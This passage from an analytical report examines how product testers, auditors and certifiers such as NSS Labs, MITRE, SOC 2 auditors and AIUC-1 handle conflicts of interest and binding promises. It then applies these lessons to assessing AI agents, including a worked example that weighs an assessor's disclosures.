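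By then, NSS had changed how it published its results. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* describes a 2019 group test in which NSS hid the names of vendors with low scores, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote." If a product wasn't among the named results, a buyer couldn't tell whether NSS had given it a low score or never tested it. NSS closed in October 2020. The pandemic and the price of its reports may have contributed as much as the lawsuits, so the closure isn't good evidence that vendors can put a tester they dislike out of business.

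### What AMTSO requires testers to disclose

Vendors had a lot of influence over AMTSO's rules. Of the 15 people listed as members of the working group for AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), ten worked for vendors and two for testing labs. Even so, much of the standard is sensible. Testers must notify vendors of their test plan at least five business days before a test. The plan must explain the method, the product versions, the source of the malware samples, the scoring and any process for disputes. Testers must also disclose how they funded the test and any material conflict of interest.

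Vendors that formally take part must also disclose any feature they know prevents accurate testing, and any important difference between the product they submit and the one they sell. AMTSO calls a version made to do unusually well in tests a "golden sample". An AI developer could produce one by adding a filter that ordinary customers don't get, so a standard for AI assessments should include the same disclosure rule.

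NSS's comparison with exam answers was only partly fair. Under the standard, testers should avoid giving vendors enough information to influence the results, but participating vendors may check that the tester has configured their product correctly. That check might have caught the mistake with Falcon. It seems reasonable to let vendors inspect the settings but not the samples.

The standard's main weakness is that a tester can comply while keeping very generous terms for vendors. AMTSO itself warns that compliance doesn't assure accurate results. *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), a test plan from the Polish foundation AVLab, affirms compliance and offers vendors such terms. AVLab charges nothing to include a product once. Vendors pay for continuous participation, and the fee buys them detailed data and the right to use AVLab's logos and certificates in their marketing.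 If a vendor disputes a result, the two sides can agree to remove the disputed samples, publish the result without the product's name, or not publish it.

From 2026 a product has to stop 99.6% of samples to earn AVLab's top certificate. A product that misses 5 out of 500 scores 99.0% and doesn't qualify. If the vendor disputes four of those misses and AVLab agrees to remove them, the product has one miss in 496, scores 99.8% and gets the certificate. Some samples turn out to be harmless, and a tester should remove those. But vendors have little reason to dispute samples that their product caught, so the corrections will mostly raise scores.

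AVLab deserves credit for publishing these terms. The plan doesn't promise to report how many samples and products dropped out after a dispute, so readers should ask.

### MITRE's evaluations

The American nonprofit MITRE has tested security products every year since 2019. Its staff imitate a known group of attackers and record what each product detects. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE publishes the results without ranking them. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that the aim is to help organisations find products that suit them.

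In the 2025 round, several of the 11 participants claimed 100% detection, according to OffSeq's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. Vendors can all claim to have won because the test measures several things. These results are invented:

| Product | Attack steps detected | Attack steps blocked | Alerts raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 4,000 |
| B | 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 300 |
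| C | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 12 |

Product A's maker can truthfully advertise perfect detection, Product B's the best protection, and Product C's the fewest interruptions. But a small company with nobody to read 4,000 alerts might be worst off with Product A.

To produce a single ranking, someone would have to decide how to weigh missed attacks against the number of alerts, and buyers would disagree about that. MITRE could publish two or three rankings for different kinds of buyer, such as a bank with a round-the-clock security team and a small firm with none, and show how it weighted each measure. An AI assessor that scores both harmful answers and needless refusals could do the same.

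Techzine Global's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test" because MITRE announces the threats beforehand and lets vendors adjust their products during the test. This helps vendors improve, but the results are closer to what a product can do with the vendor's engineers present than to what an ordinary customer will get.

#### The withdrawals

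Participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly pulled out of the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on their products. Microsoft had used its earlier result in its marketing as recently as December 2024.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that taking part uses a lot of vendors' resources, that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard, and that a forum where vendors helped to set its objectives had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor pointed out that MITRE had begun counting alerts in 2024, which made it harder to look good by flagging everything. But a CrowdStrike engineering director dismissed the evaluations as "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity. These comments, all reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull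 Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), don't settle whether the three companies left because the test was bad or because it had become harder to do well on.

Each departure also makes the next one less embarrassing. Suppose 95% of vendors with strong products take part and 70% of those with weak ones. The likelihood ratio of staying away, strong to weak, is then 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, so a vendor's absence counts heavily against its product. If participation falls to 40% and 30%, the ratio is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, and absence is almost no evidence of a weak product. A voluntary test can therefore lose much of its power over vendors quite suddenly. AI developers could weaken a voluntary AI test in the same way, since they can also decline to be assessed.

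MITRE has tried to recover. It set up an advisory council for the wider programme in February 2026 and promised a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round (MITRE, 2026).

It also has a new rival called PIVOT, which SE Labs, a British testing firm, announced on September 15. In PIVOT, SE Labs staff imitate state-backed hackers and criminal groups. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have confirmed they are taking part. SE Labs planned to finish testing in October and publish in January 2027.

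Two features of PIVOT are worth copying. SE Labs will show its underlying evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester before publication, so readers won't have to rely on SE Labs alone. These five vendors have also announced their participation in advance, so anyone can check whether they all appear in the January results. That check won't work for a vendor that joined without announcing it and then dropped out.

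### SOC 2 reports and tests of resistance

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls, the procedures that protect its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

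For example, a supplier may require a manager to approve every employee's access to customer data. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 access records and check each for the approval. If all 25 have it, approvals could still be missing from as many as about 11% of all records, but the supplier is evidently making some effort to follow its rule.

The auditor could do all of this properly without attacking the product. Even if a manager had approved every employee's access, an outsider might be able to trick the supplier's AI agent into revealing a customer's file, and somebody has to try it to find out. Suppliers often commission such attacks separately, and a SOC 2 auditor may check that they did, but confirming that a test took place doesn't show whether it was any good.

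Buyers can also make the reverse mistake. An agent could resist 500 attacks in a test while its developer leaves customers' files open to every employee, so a buyer that cares about both risks needs both kinds of evidence.

The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor for a SOC 2 report, and decides which systems and optional subjects, such as privacy, the report will cover. A logo on the supplier's website doesn't show what the audit covered or found, so a buyer should read the report itself. The buyer should first check that the description of the system includes the product on offer, and then read the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed.

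### Questions for an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), raises all of these problems. AIUC has a joint offering with the AICPA, so some buyers will see the certificate alongside the accountants' reports they already know. Buyers should note for each requirement whether the assessor attacked the agent, inspected a working control or read a policy. Two certificates with the same name can provide very different levels of assurance if one rests mostly on paperwork.

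How often testers repeat the attacks is just as important. A developer that updates its agent every two weeks will have changed it about 26 times before an annual certificate expires. A buyer who checks at a random moment will find that the last test is, on average, six months old if tests are yearly and about six weeks old if they are quarterly. The certificate should show the date of the last test and the version tested, and list the changes that require a new test, which should surely include switching the agent to a different underlying model.

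A good certifier may have a low failure rate because it lets applicants fix their problems and try again. The share of applicants that failed at the first attempt is more useful, along with examples of what they had to fix. TRUSTe's claim that every applicant made changes would have been much more convincing if TRUSTe had described them.

A certifier's record of withdrawing certificates is evidence of whether it keeps checking the agents it has certified. If 3% of certified agents develop a serious problem each year, a certifier with 200 current certificates should suspend or withdraw about six a year. If it has withdrawn none in several years, either its clients are exceptionally good or it isn't looking for problems. Certifiers should publish which certificates they withdraw and when, since customers who bought an agent because of its certificate need to know.

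A developer might also certify only its simplest agent but display the certification logo for all its agents, much as HireVue based a broad claim on a narrow audit. A buyer should ask who chose the agent, settings and attacks for the test.

AIUC's plan to combine certification with insurance could, like a warranty, give it better incentives than TRUSTe had. TRUSTe collected a fee for each site it certified and lost little if the site misbehaved. AIUC would have similar incentives if it earned a fee for every certificate while an outside insurer paid the claims. Insurance also attracts customers who expect to need it, so the developers most eager for a combined certificate and policy may be those with the riskiest agents.

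### Where AI differs

SiteAdvisor could check half a million websites cheaply, using tests with fairly clear results, such as whether junk mail arrived. AI agents are harder to compare because many work only inside a customer's systems and people disagree about which answers are harmful. An AI certificate could therefore be as misleading as TRUSTe's for years without anyone being able to prove it.

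NSS could also buy Falcon from a reseller when CrowdStrike stopped cooperating. Nobody can buy an unreleased AI model, so a developer that dislikes its assessor can prevent the test. AI agents already on sale are closer to the antivirus case, if their licences allow outside testing.

AI buyers may have an advantage over the shoppers TRUSTe's seal was aimed at, who only glanced at a logo. A bank choosing an AI agent, for example, can demand the full report and refuse to buy without it. But if the bank only wants a certificate for its files, it will be as easy to satisfy as the shoppers were.

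A regulator could eventually repeat Edelman's comparison for AI by running the same attacks on certified and uncertified agents that do similar work. If the true failure rates were 40% for uncertified agents and 20% for certified ones, the regulator would need to test about 80 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It should choose the certified agents itself from the certifier's full list, because a certifier asked to supply 80 would probably send its best.

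## Checking promises that bind the assessor

AI assessors sometimes make promises, such as never accepting a fee that depends on the result. A promise like this deserves weight if people would notice the assessor breaking it and the assessor would suffer for it. Otherwise it deserves little weight. For example, TRUSTe promised to review every member each year, but shoppers had no way to notice when it didn't.

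### How a commitment works

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls having the idea in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Someone who is free to give in will come under pressure to do so. A union leader who has publicly vowed to resign if she accepts less than 5% is harder to push down to 3%, as long as the employer knows about the vow and expects her to keep it.

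Suppose again that an assessor would lose a $400,000 contract by reporting a flaw. If it had made a promise that would cost it more than $400,000 for hiding the flaw, the developer would have little to gain by asking it to stay quiet. So the promise partly protects the assessor from pressure by its client.

An assessor that cares only about money will keep a promise if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking it

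If an assessor would gain $400,000 by breaking a promise and has an 80% chance of getting caught, any penalty above $500,000 makes the breach unprofitable on average. If the chance is only 20%, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. Making breaches easier to detect may therefore be cheaper than raising the penalty.

A strong commitment can't make a firm competent, but it can improve the conduct even of a firm that readers have no reason to trust, because the penalty for breaking it applies whatever the firm is like.

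### Five tests for a promise

1. **Is it specific?** A firm can't really break a promise to "avoid conflicts of interest", because it decides what counts as one. It can break a promise to own no shares in any company it assesses.
2. **Is it dated, and does the firm keep the old versions?** If not, the firm can rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient.
3. **Could an outsider see a breach?** Anyone can notice a missing report if the firm promised one by 1 March. Hardly anyone can see a side payment.
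4. **Who imposes the penalty?** A court or a regulator may act when the firm would prefer to forgive itself.
5. **What does keeping it cost the firm?** Refusing something that nobody offers is free, so unreliable firms will promise it too.

### Fees, consulting and job moves

Apollo Research, a commercial assessor, published several promises on November 26, 2025, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. One is that it doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome. This promise is specific and dated, but outsiders can't see Apollo's contracts, and Apollo names no outside checker and no penalty for breaking it. The promise is also easy to keep, since OpenAI says it doesn't offer such pay.

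Apollo also promises not to take separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Two months later it became a company and raised money, so outsiders could check whether it had kept this promise. It listed ten backers, none of them an AI developer. Investors had offered more money than Apollo wanted, so it probably gave up little by keeping the promise.

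In the same announcement, Apollo said it was starting to build monitoring products for frontier AI companies. The promise covers only grants and investments, so it doesn't rule out selling these products to a developer Apollo evaluates. Apollo wrote the promise before announcing the product business, and should now update it to cover sales.

Evident, a commercial firm that ranks companies on their use of AI, has a stricter rule on shareholding than Apollo. Its *Principles of Independence* bars employees from owning stock in any individual company in its index, and from giving gifts to those companies or accepting gifts from them. Apollo only keeps people with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company. Evident's rule is easier to state and to follow, but outsiders still can't check employees' brokerage accounts to confirm compliance.

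An outside body sometimes enforces an assessor's promise not to consult for the clients it assesses. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the firms that certify organisations against it. National accreditation bodies check these certifiers and can stop recognising them. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the ISO/IEC 42006 rules in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

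A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may point out where a client could improve, but may not recommend a specific solution. If a certifier has done a client's internal audits, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. People who have advised a client should also stay off its audits for at least two years.

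These rules cost certifiers revenue, because a firm that has just found a problem is well placed to sell the solution. Their weakness is that violations are hard to detect. On NABCB's checklist, certifiers list the document that addresses each rule, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no". This can confirm that a certifier has a policy against consulting, but someone would have to look at its invoices to find secret consulting.

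The rules also apply to a type of certificate, not to all of a firm's work. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that certifies against ISO/IEC 42001, is also an auditor for AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents. Schellman (2026) says its AIUC-1 work includes "certification guidance". This may mean only that it explains the requirements, which the ISO rules would also allow. But a buyer shouldn't assume that the ISO ban on tailored advice covers an AIUC-1 certificate.

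Cooling-off periods, which make testers wait before joining a client, seem to be rarer. Apollo's published norms don't include one. Developers probably offer some of the best jobs open to testers, so a waiting period would make it harder for an assessor to hire. An assessor that makes this promise anyway gives evidence that it values its independence. Breaches would be easy to spot because people usually announce new jobs.

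Enforcement is harder because California, where many AI developers are based, generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from taking a job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, for example, the firm can't audit that client for about a year. An AI assessor could similarly promise not to assess a developer for a year after the developer hires one of its testers. But a developer could then get rid of a strict assessor by hiring one of its testers, so the rule would work best if someone other than the developer picked the replacement.

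### Publication, corrections and secret tests

The nonprofit SecureBio makes unusually detailed promises about publication. It controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers can read a report in advance and identify confidential business information, but they may not remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also promises to say whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Readers can check that promise by looking for the statement in any report with redactions.

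SecureBio publishes its own report or statement only where "public disclosure is appropriate", and it decides when that is. It has good reason to be cautious, since some details could help someone make a biological weapon. But if no report appears, readers can't tell whether the findings were too dangerous to publish or just unwelcome.

FAR.AI, another nonprofit, is more specific in *We are committed to transparency*. It may withhold a result if publishing it would clearly harm safety, for example by revealing a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, but not to protect a company from competitive harm. It also says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Giving up income is much better evidence than a promise, though FAR.AI would be more convincing if it said how many contracts it refused or what they were worth.

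Apollo, by contrast, starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff need a reason to share more. This may be wise for research that could be misused, but it means Apollo can stay silent about a finding without breaking any of its norms.

SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it discovers errors or changes its mind, and to keep a time-stamped log of changes to its practices. The log satisfies the second test if it includes the old wording. The promise about corrections is harder to check, because outsiders rarely know what an assessor has discovered. But they can check it when they have reported an error themselves. For example, a regulator that finds a mistake in a report could note how long the correction takes.

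SecureBio also keeps some of its test tasks secret from everyone outside the organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on tasks that others have seen. Suppose a model gets 85% of 200 shared tasks right but only 65% of 200 equally difficult secret ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be luck, and the shared tasks have probably leaked into the model's training. But if SecureBio let a developer see the secret tasks, scores on those would rise too and the gap would vanish. Someone else would have to write similar tasks to detect this.

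Vals AI, a commercial firm, makes a similar promise about the test questions behind its published scores. It also licenses a separate set of private questions to companies and offers statistical proof that results on the two sets are correlated. The correlation makes the licence more useful but could undermine the ranking, because a developer that tunes its model on the licensed questions may raise its published score without seeing the secret ones. Vals AI could therefore keep its promise and still give paying developers an advantage.

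*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a broader version of this worry, about private evaluators that do business with the companies whose models they score. A public body could hold the questions instead. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced a programme that scores models on data their developers can't access (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). NIST doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it has less to gain from letting one of them see the data.

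### The pymetrics audit

In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a startup whose software used games to screen job applicants. They settled the main rules by contract before they began and later published the contract, which shows in detail how an assessor and a paying client can limit each other's freedom.

pymetrics paid $104,465 in three equal instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the end of the project, and the report within 60 days, so the auditors could wait for the money before handing over their findings. They did so, according to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The money went to the university as a grant, and pymetrics didn't pay the auditors directly as contractors.

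The contract gave Northeastern University full editorial control of the report. pymetrics had 30 days to review any publication and could ask the university to remove proprietary information, but it couldn't edit the text or otherwise limit its distribution. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could use the 30 days to start fixing the problems and have the report mention the fixes. Either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The project was due to finish on July 31, so after early May pymetrics could no longer have used that clause to stop it early.

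The auditors also kept their tests secret from pymetrics, even when they needed its help to run the code. They found that the software correctly applied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. They couldn't get a biased model past the software's checks by feeding it manipulated data. They found that an employee could upload a model without checking it for bias, but judged that pymetrics' manual reviews gave reasonable protection against this.

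The same advance agreement limited what the result covered. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't examine whether the games predicted job performance. The auditors received a sample of recent projects that pymetrics had picked, and they had to trust that it was random.

The promises do well on most of the five tests. They were specific and dated, and Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page has the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report, so outsiders can compare them. Enforcement was weaker because only the university and pymetrics could sue over the contract. If the auditors had dropped an unfavourable finding, an applicant would have had no remedy under it.

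The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also had to sign a promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics. This protected pymetrics' trade secrets, but a reader worried about his independence would have wanted him to promise not to work for pymetrics itself. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees. According to the paper, they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results, and the auditors alone wrote the original report.

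### Deposits, liability and insurance

An assessor can bind itself more tightly by putting money at risk. To compare the options, suppose again that an assessor would gain $400,000 by hiding a flaw, with a 20% chance that someone proves it did. All amounts in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | What the assessor loses if caught | Average loss from hiding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays the whole fee before seeing the findings | Nothing | $0 |
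| Assessor is liable up to the amount of its fee | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Assessor loses an insurer's bonus for low claims | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Assessor forfeits a deposit held by a neutral party | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Assessor is liable for a $10 million accident | $2.5 million, everything it owns | $500,000 |

Only the last arrangement would make honesty more profitable, and only because the firm has $2.5 million to lose. A firm with $1 million would lose an average of $200,000, however large the accident.

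Payment in advance is still useful, because the client can't threaten to withhold the fee. If the fee is larger or the parties don't trust each other, a neutral third party could hold the money in escrow and release it when the assessor delivers the report, whatever its conclusion. Neither method removes the assessor's hope of another contract. A large enough deposit, forfeited if the assessor breaks a promise, could outweigh that hope, but somebody neutral would have to decide whether the assessor had broken the promise.

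Contracts often limit an assessor's liability. Northeastern's liability to pymetrics could not exceed the fee, which is understandable for a university but leaves little to deter a dishonest assessor. Assessors can also choose methods that reduce their liability. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, published on a British government site, lists this among the reasons for the firm's approach. BABL AI checks evidence the client provides instead of carrying out the bias assessment itself, which is also faster and cheaper.

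Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers need insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. The requirement excludes product liability, so the cover may not compensate someone injured by a certified company's AI system. Insurance also weakens the commitment a little, because a careless certifier loses less of its own money when the insurer pays.

Liability probably works best for false statements about plain facts. A court can establish whether an assessor owned shares in a client much more easily than whether its testers should have found a particular flaw. Liability for false statements also poses little risk to honest firms, whereas liability for every missed flaw could lead them to give up difficult work or write vaguer reports.

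#### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, sells insurance for the AI agents it certifies. Its chief executive told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk." The voice company ElevenLabs bought the first policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

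As Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with companies paying for their own bond ratings. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

The strength of that reply depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that a partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission that may include a bonus if claims are low. Mindgard sells AI security testing and cites unnamed media reports, so this needs confirming. If it is right, AIUC's position resembles the third row of the table more than the last. The insurer would have a much stronger reason than AIUC to care whether AIUC's tests were good, and it could drop AIUC after heavy losses.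 Buyers should ask AIUC what share of a claim it pays itself.

They should also ask what happens when a certified agent fails one of the quarterly tests. Mindgard found no published procedure for this. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether AIUC has enforced its rules or quietly let the agent keep its certificate.

#### Publication by somebody else

An assessor can also give up its power to withhold reports. It could send each finished report to a regulator on the day the client receives it, and the regulator could remove anything dangerous and publish the report 60 days later. The client would then gain nothing by pressing the assessor to suppress the report.

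New York City's hiring law works a little like this, because employers must publish the audit summary. BABL AI (2023) audited the pymetrics tool, and the media company Paramount posted the summary. But an employer with a bad result can ignore the law, as many may have done. Somebody without a stake in the result should therefore control publication. Even then, the assessor could soften the report before sending it, and only someone who repeated the tests would find out.

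### Rules proposed by firms that would profit

Assessors sometimes ask the government to bind the whole industry. On November 6 Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, pointed out in Fortune that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods, independent checks on assessors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. A note above the article discloses that Schellman sells the accredited services it discusses.

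There is a good public-interest case for this, because many assessors are new and buyers can't easily tell which ones are competent. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every auditor needs some skill in AI, and the team together must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the client's management system that failed. Desai also concedes that experience in assurance doesn't automatically qualify someone to assess every aspect of an AI system, which the head of an assurance firm might not volunteer.

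But Schellman would probably gain from an accreditation rule. The American accreditation body ANAB accredited it for ISO 42001 before any other certifier (Schellman, 2024), so it has already done the work of getting accredited. Desai also praises a new offering that combines AIUC-1 certificates with accountants' reports, without mentioning in that passage that Schellman was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor.

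Economists have long worried about such proposals. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, with occupational licensing as one of his examples. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more.

Suppose accreditation costs every assessor $300,000 a year. That is $1,000 per assessment for a firm that does 300 a year and $15,000 for a firm that does 20. If prices then rise by $5,000 per assessment and nobody loses clients, the large firm earns $1.5 million more and ends up $1.2 million ahead, or the full $1.5 million ahead if it was already accredited. The small firm earns only $100,000 more and ends up $200,000 behind. It might leave the market, even if its testers are better.

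Desai wants standards to be practical for smaller developers, who could become Schellman's clients. Smaller assessors, who compete with Schellman, would also need standards that are practical for them. An accreditation designed for management systems might exclude teams that are excellent at attacking models but have never audited a company's policies.

A regulator can separate the public interest from the firm's interest by asking whether the firm would adopt the rule today, alone and to its own disadvantage. Some parts of Desai's proposal do better on this test than others.

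| Proposed rule | What Schellman could do now | Likely cost to Schellman |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum qualifications | Little more, since it already has accreditation | Very low |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Publish its income from AIUC-1 work and its largest clients' shares of revenue | Moderate |
| Independent quality checks | Publish what outside reviewers found wrong with its work | Possibly high |
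| Clear scope and limits | List what each certificate excludes in its public directory | Moderate, if clients prefer a simple logo |

Schellman's public directory marks suspended certificates, so outsiders can see when it has acted against a client. But its *ISO Business Policy* keeps complaints about the firm or its clients private unless a court requires otherwise. A good way for Schellman to follow its own advice would be to publish a yearly count of complaints and their outcomes.

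A firm's refusal to follow a rule before its rivals do doesn't prove that the rule is bad. If only one assessor published its clients' failures, it might lose all its clients to more discreet rivals, yet buyers could be much better off if every assessor had to publish them. That is a standard reason for having rules. The regulator should ask whether the firm would still support the rule if complying cost every assessor the same amount per assessment.

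AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives less reason to worry about rivals being shut out. AIUC wants financial institutions to get documented assurance for each high-risk use of AI and to refresh it when appropriate. But it says the requirements needn't prescribe a particular certification framework, so competitors could offer the assurance too. AIUC would still benefit from the extra demand, particularly since it already sells certificates for individual agents and retests those agents every quarter.

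SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so it also has an interest in how widely others adopt the standard. But it already follows AEF-1 voluntarily, including the requirements to disclose conflicts of interest and keep developers from controlling its work. A regulator still has to judge whether each provision is good, but at least SecureBio isn't asking others to accept burdens it has avoided itself.

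## Weighing a complete report: a worked example

The assessor, developer and report here are invented, but the setting is realistic. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan uses AI to look for errors in food-aid cases before caseworkers approve them, and that the state hasn't disclosed how often the AI flags a case wrongly. An earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings, and 93% turned out to be wrong.

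Suppose a state benefits office wants an AI agent that approves or rejects food-aid applications without a caseworker. The developer paid a for-profit assessor $180,000 to test it. The assessor sent the agent 400 made-up applications, all of which qualified for aid. The agent wrongly rejected six, and the assessor passed it because the limit was eight.

The assessor also made four disclosures about itself:

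- It stated its fee, but not what share of its revenue the fee represented.
- Two weeks before testing, it announced that all the applications would be in English and that it wouldn't try to fool the agent with forged documents.
- It has released three unfavourable reports on other systems, without giving the total number of its assessments.
- It promises never to accept a fee that depends on the result.

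The office should first decide what it would count as a serious flaw. Here, a serious flaw means that the agent often rejects people who qualify. The main error rate for American food aid leaves out these rejections, so an agent could improve the state's figures while turning away hungry families.

### Going through the checks

The last column gives a defensible range for each likelihood ratio. The ranges are judgements.

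| Check | Verified | Only asserted | Missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | The $180,000 fee | Share of revenue, other services, job talks | 1 to 2 |
| Choice and payment | The developer chose and paid the assessor | The fee was fixed in advance | Whether other assessors tested the agent first | 1 |
| Limitations | An archived copy confirms the date, and the report matches the plan | No testing took place before that date | Limits on the assessor's access | 1.5 to 4 |
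| Unfavourable results | The three reports exist | They are typical of the firm's work | The total | 0.3 to 6 |
| Promise on fees | The wording and date | The firm has kept it | An outside checker and a penalty | 1 to 1.2 |

The agent has no certificate or public ranking, so there is nothing to weigh under that check.

The fact that the developer chose and paid the firm gets a ratio of 1, because most assessors, good and bad, work on these terms. The office should allow for the terms when it sets its starting probability. If it also marked this firm down for them, it would count the same fact twice.

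The promise deserves little weight because it fails most of the five tests for a promise. The dated limitations deserve more because they are specific and a sales department would rather not publish them.

The range for unfavourable results is so wide because the total number the firm found is unknown. Suppose again that reliable assessors publish 80% of their bad results and unreliable ones 10%. If the firm had found six serious faults, publishing exactly three would give a ratio of about 5.6. If it had found eight, the ratio would be about 0.28, and the three reports would count against it.

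Multiplying the low ends of all the ranges gives about 0.5, and multiplying the high ends gives about 58. Most of that spread comes from the missing total, so the total is the first thing to ask for.

### When several signals are really one

A hurried official might pick a plausible number from each range: 1.2 for the promise, 1.5 for the fee, 2 for the unfavourable reports and 3 for the dated limitations. These multiply to 10.8, which would raise a 50% chance that the assessor is reliable to about 92%. With the base rate and miss rates used earlier, a passing agent would have a 3.8% chance of a serious flaw. That is below the 6.25% limit, so the official would approve the agent.

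But multiplying is correct only if making one disclosure doesn't make the others more likely, both among reliable firms and among unreliable ones. The table uses invented percentages to show what happens when that assumption fails.

| Disclosure | Reliable firms | Unreliable firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise on fees | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Fee stated | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Three unfavourable reports | 50% | 25% | 2 |
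| Dated limitations | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| All four, if independent | 12.2% | 1.13% | 10.8 |
| All four, if many firms buy them as a package | 20% | 5% | 4 |

If the disclosures were independent, only about one unreliable firm in 90 would make all four. But if a compliance consultant sells a template with a fee statement, a promise, a form for listing limitations and advice to release a few old failures, an unreliable firm could buy all four at once. In the last row, 5% of unreliable firms make all four disclosures, so the joint ratio falls to 4 and the chance that the assessor is reliable falls from 92% to 80%.

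Accountants who write SOC 2 reports have a similar worry. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes firms whose reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with these firms, so he isn't neutral. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a more extreme allegation, by anonymous former customers of the startup Delve, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Even if Delve is right, a reader can learn little from template wording about the firm that signed the report.

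The office can check whether the assessor reuses a template by reading several of its reports together. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA now advises people who review accounting firms to do this when they suspect a problem, often with about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners. Reviewers look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, which they could easily miss if they read only one file.

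People are bad at making this correction unaided. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people double-counted signals that came partly from the same source. On a scale where 0 means correcting fully and 1 means treating the signals as independent, the median score was 0.68. Higher stakes barely lowered the median (0.65), but a simpler version of the task brought it down to 0. An office can simplify its own task by grouping disclosures that probably have the same origin and giving each group a single ratio.

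Dependence between signals can also make them stronger. The three unfavourable reports and the total each mean little alone, but together they could be very persuasive. So the office should ask how often reliable and unreliable firms would produce the whole set, rather than just multiplying the strengths of the separate signals and reducing the result.

### Counting the missing revenue share

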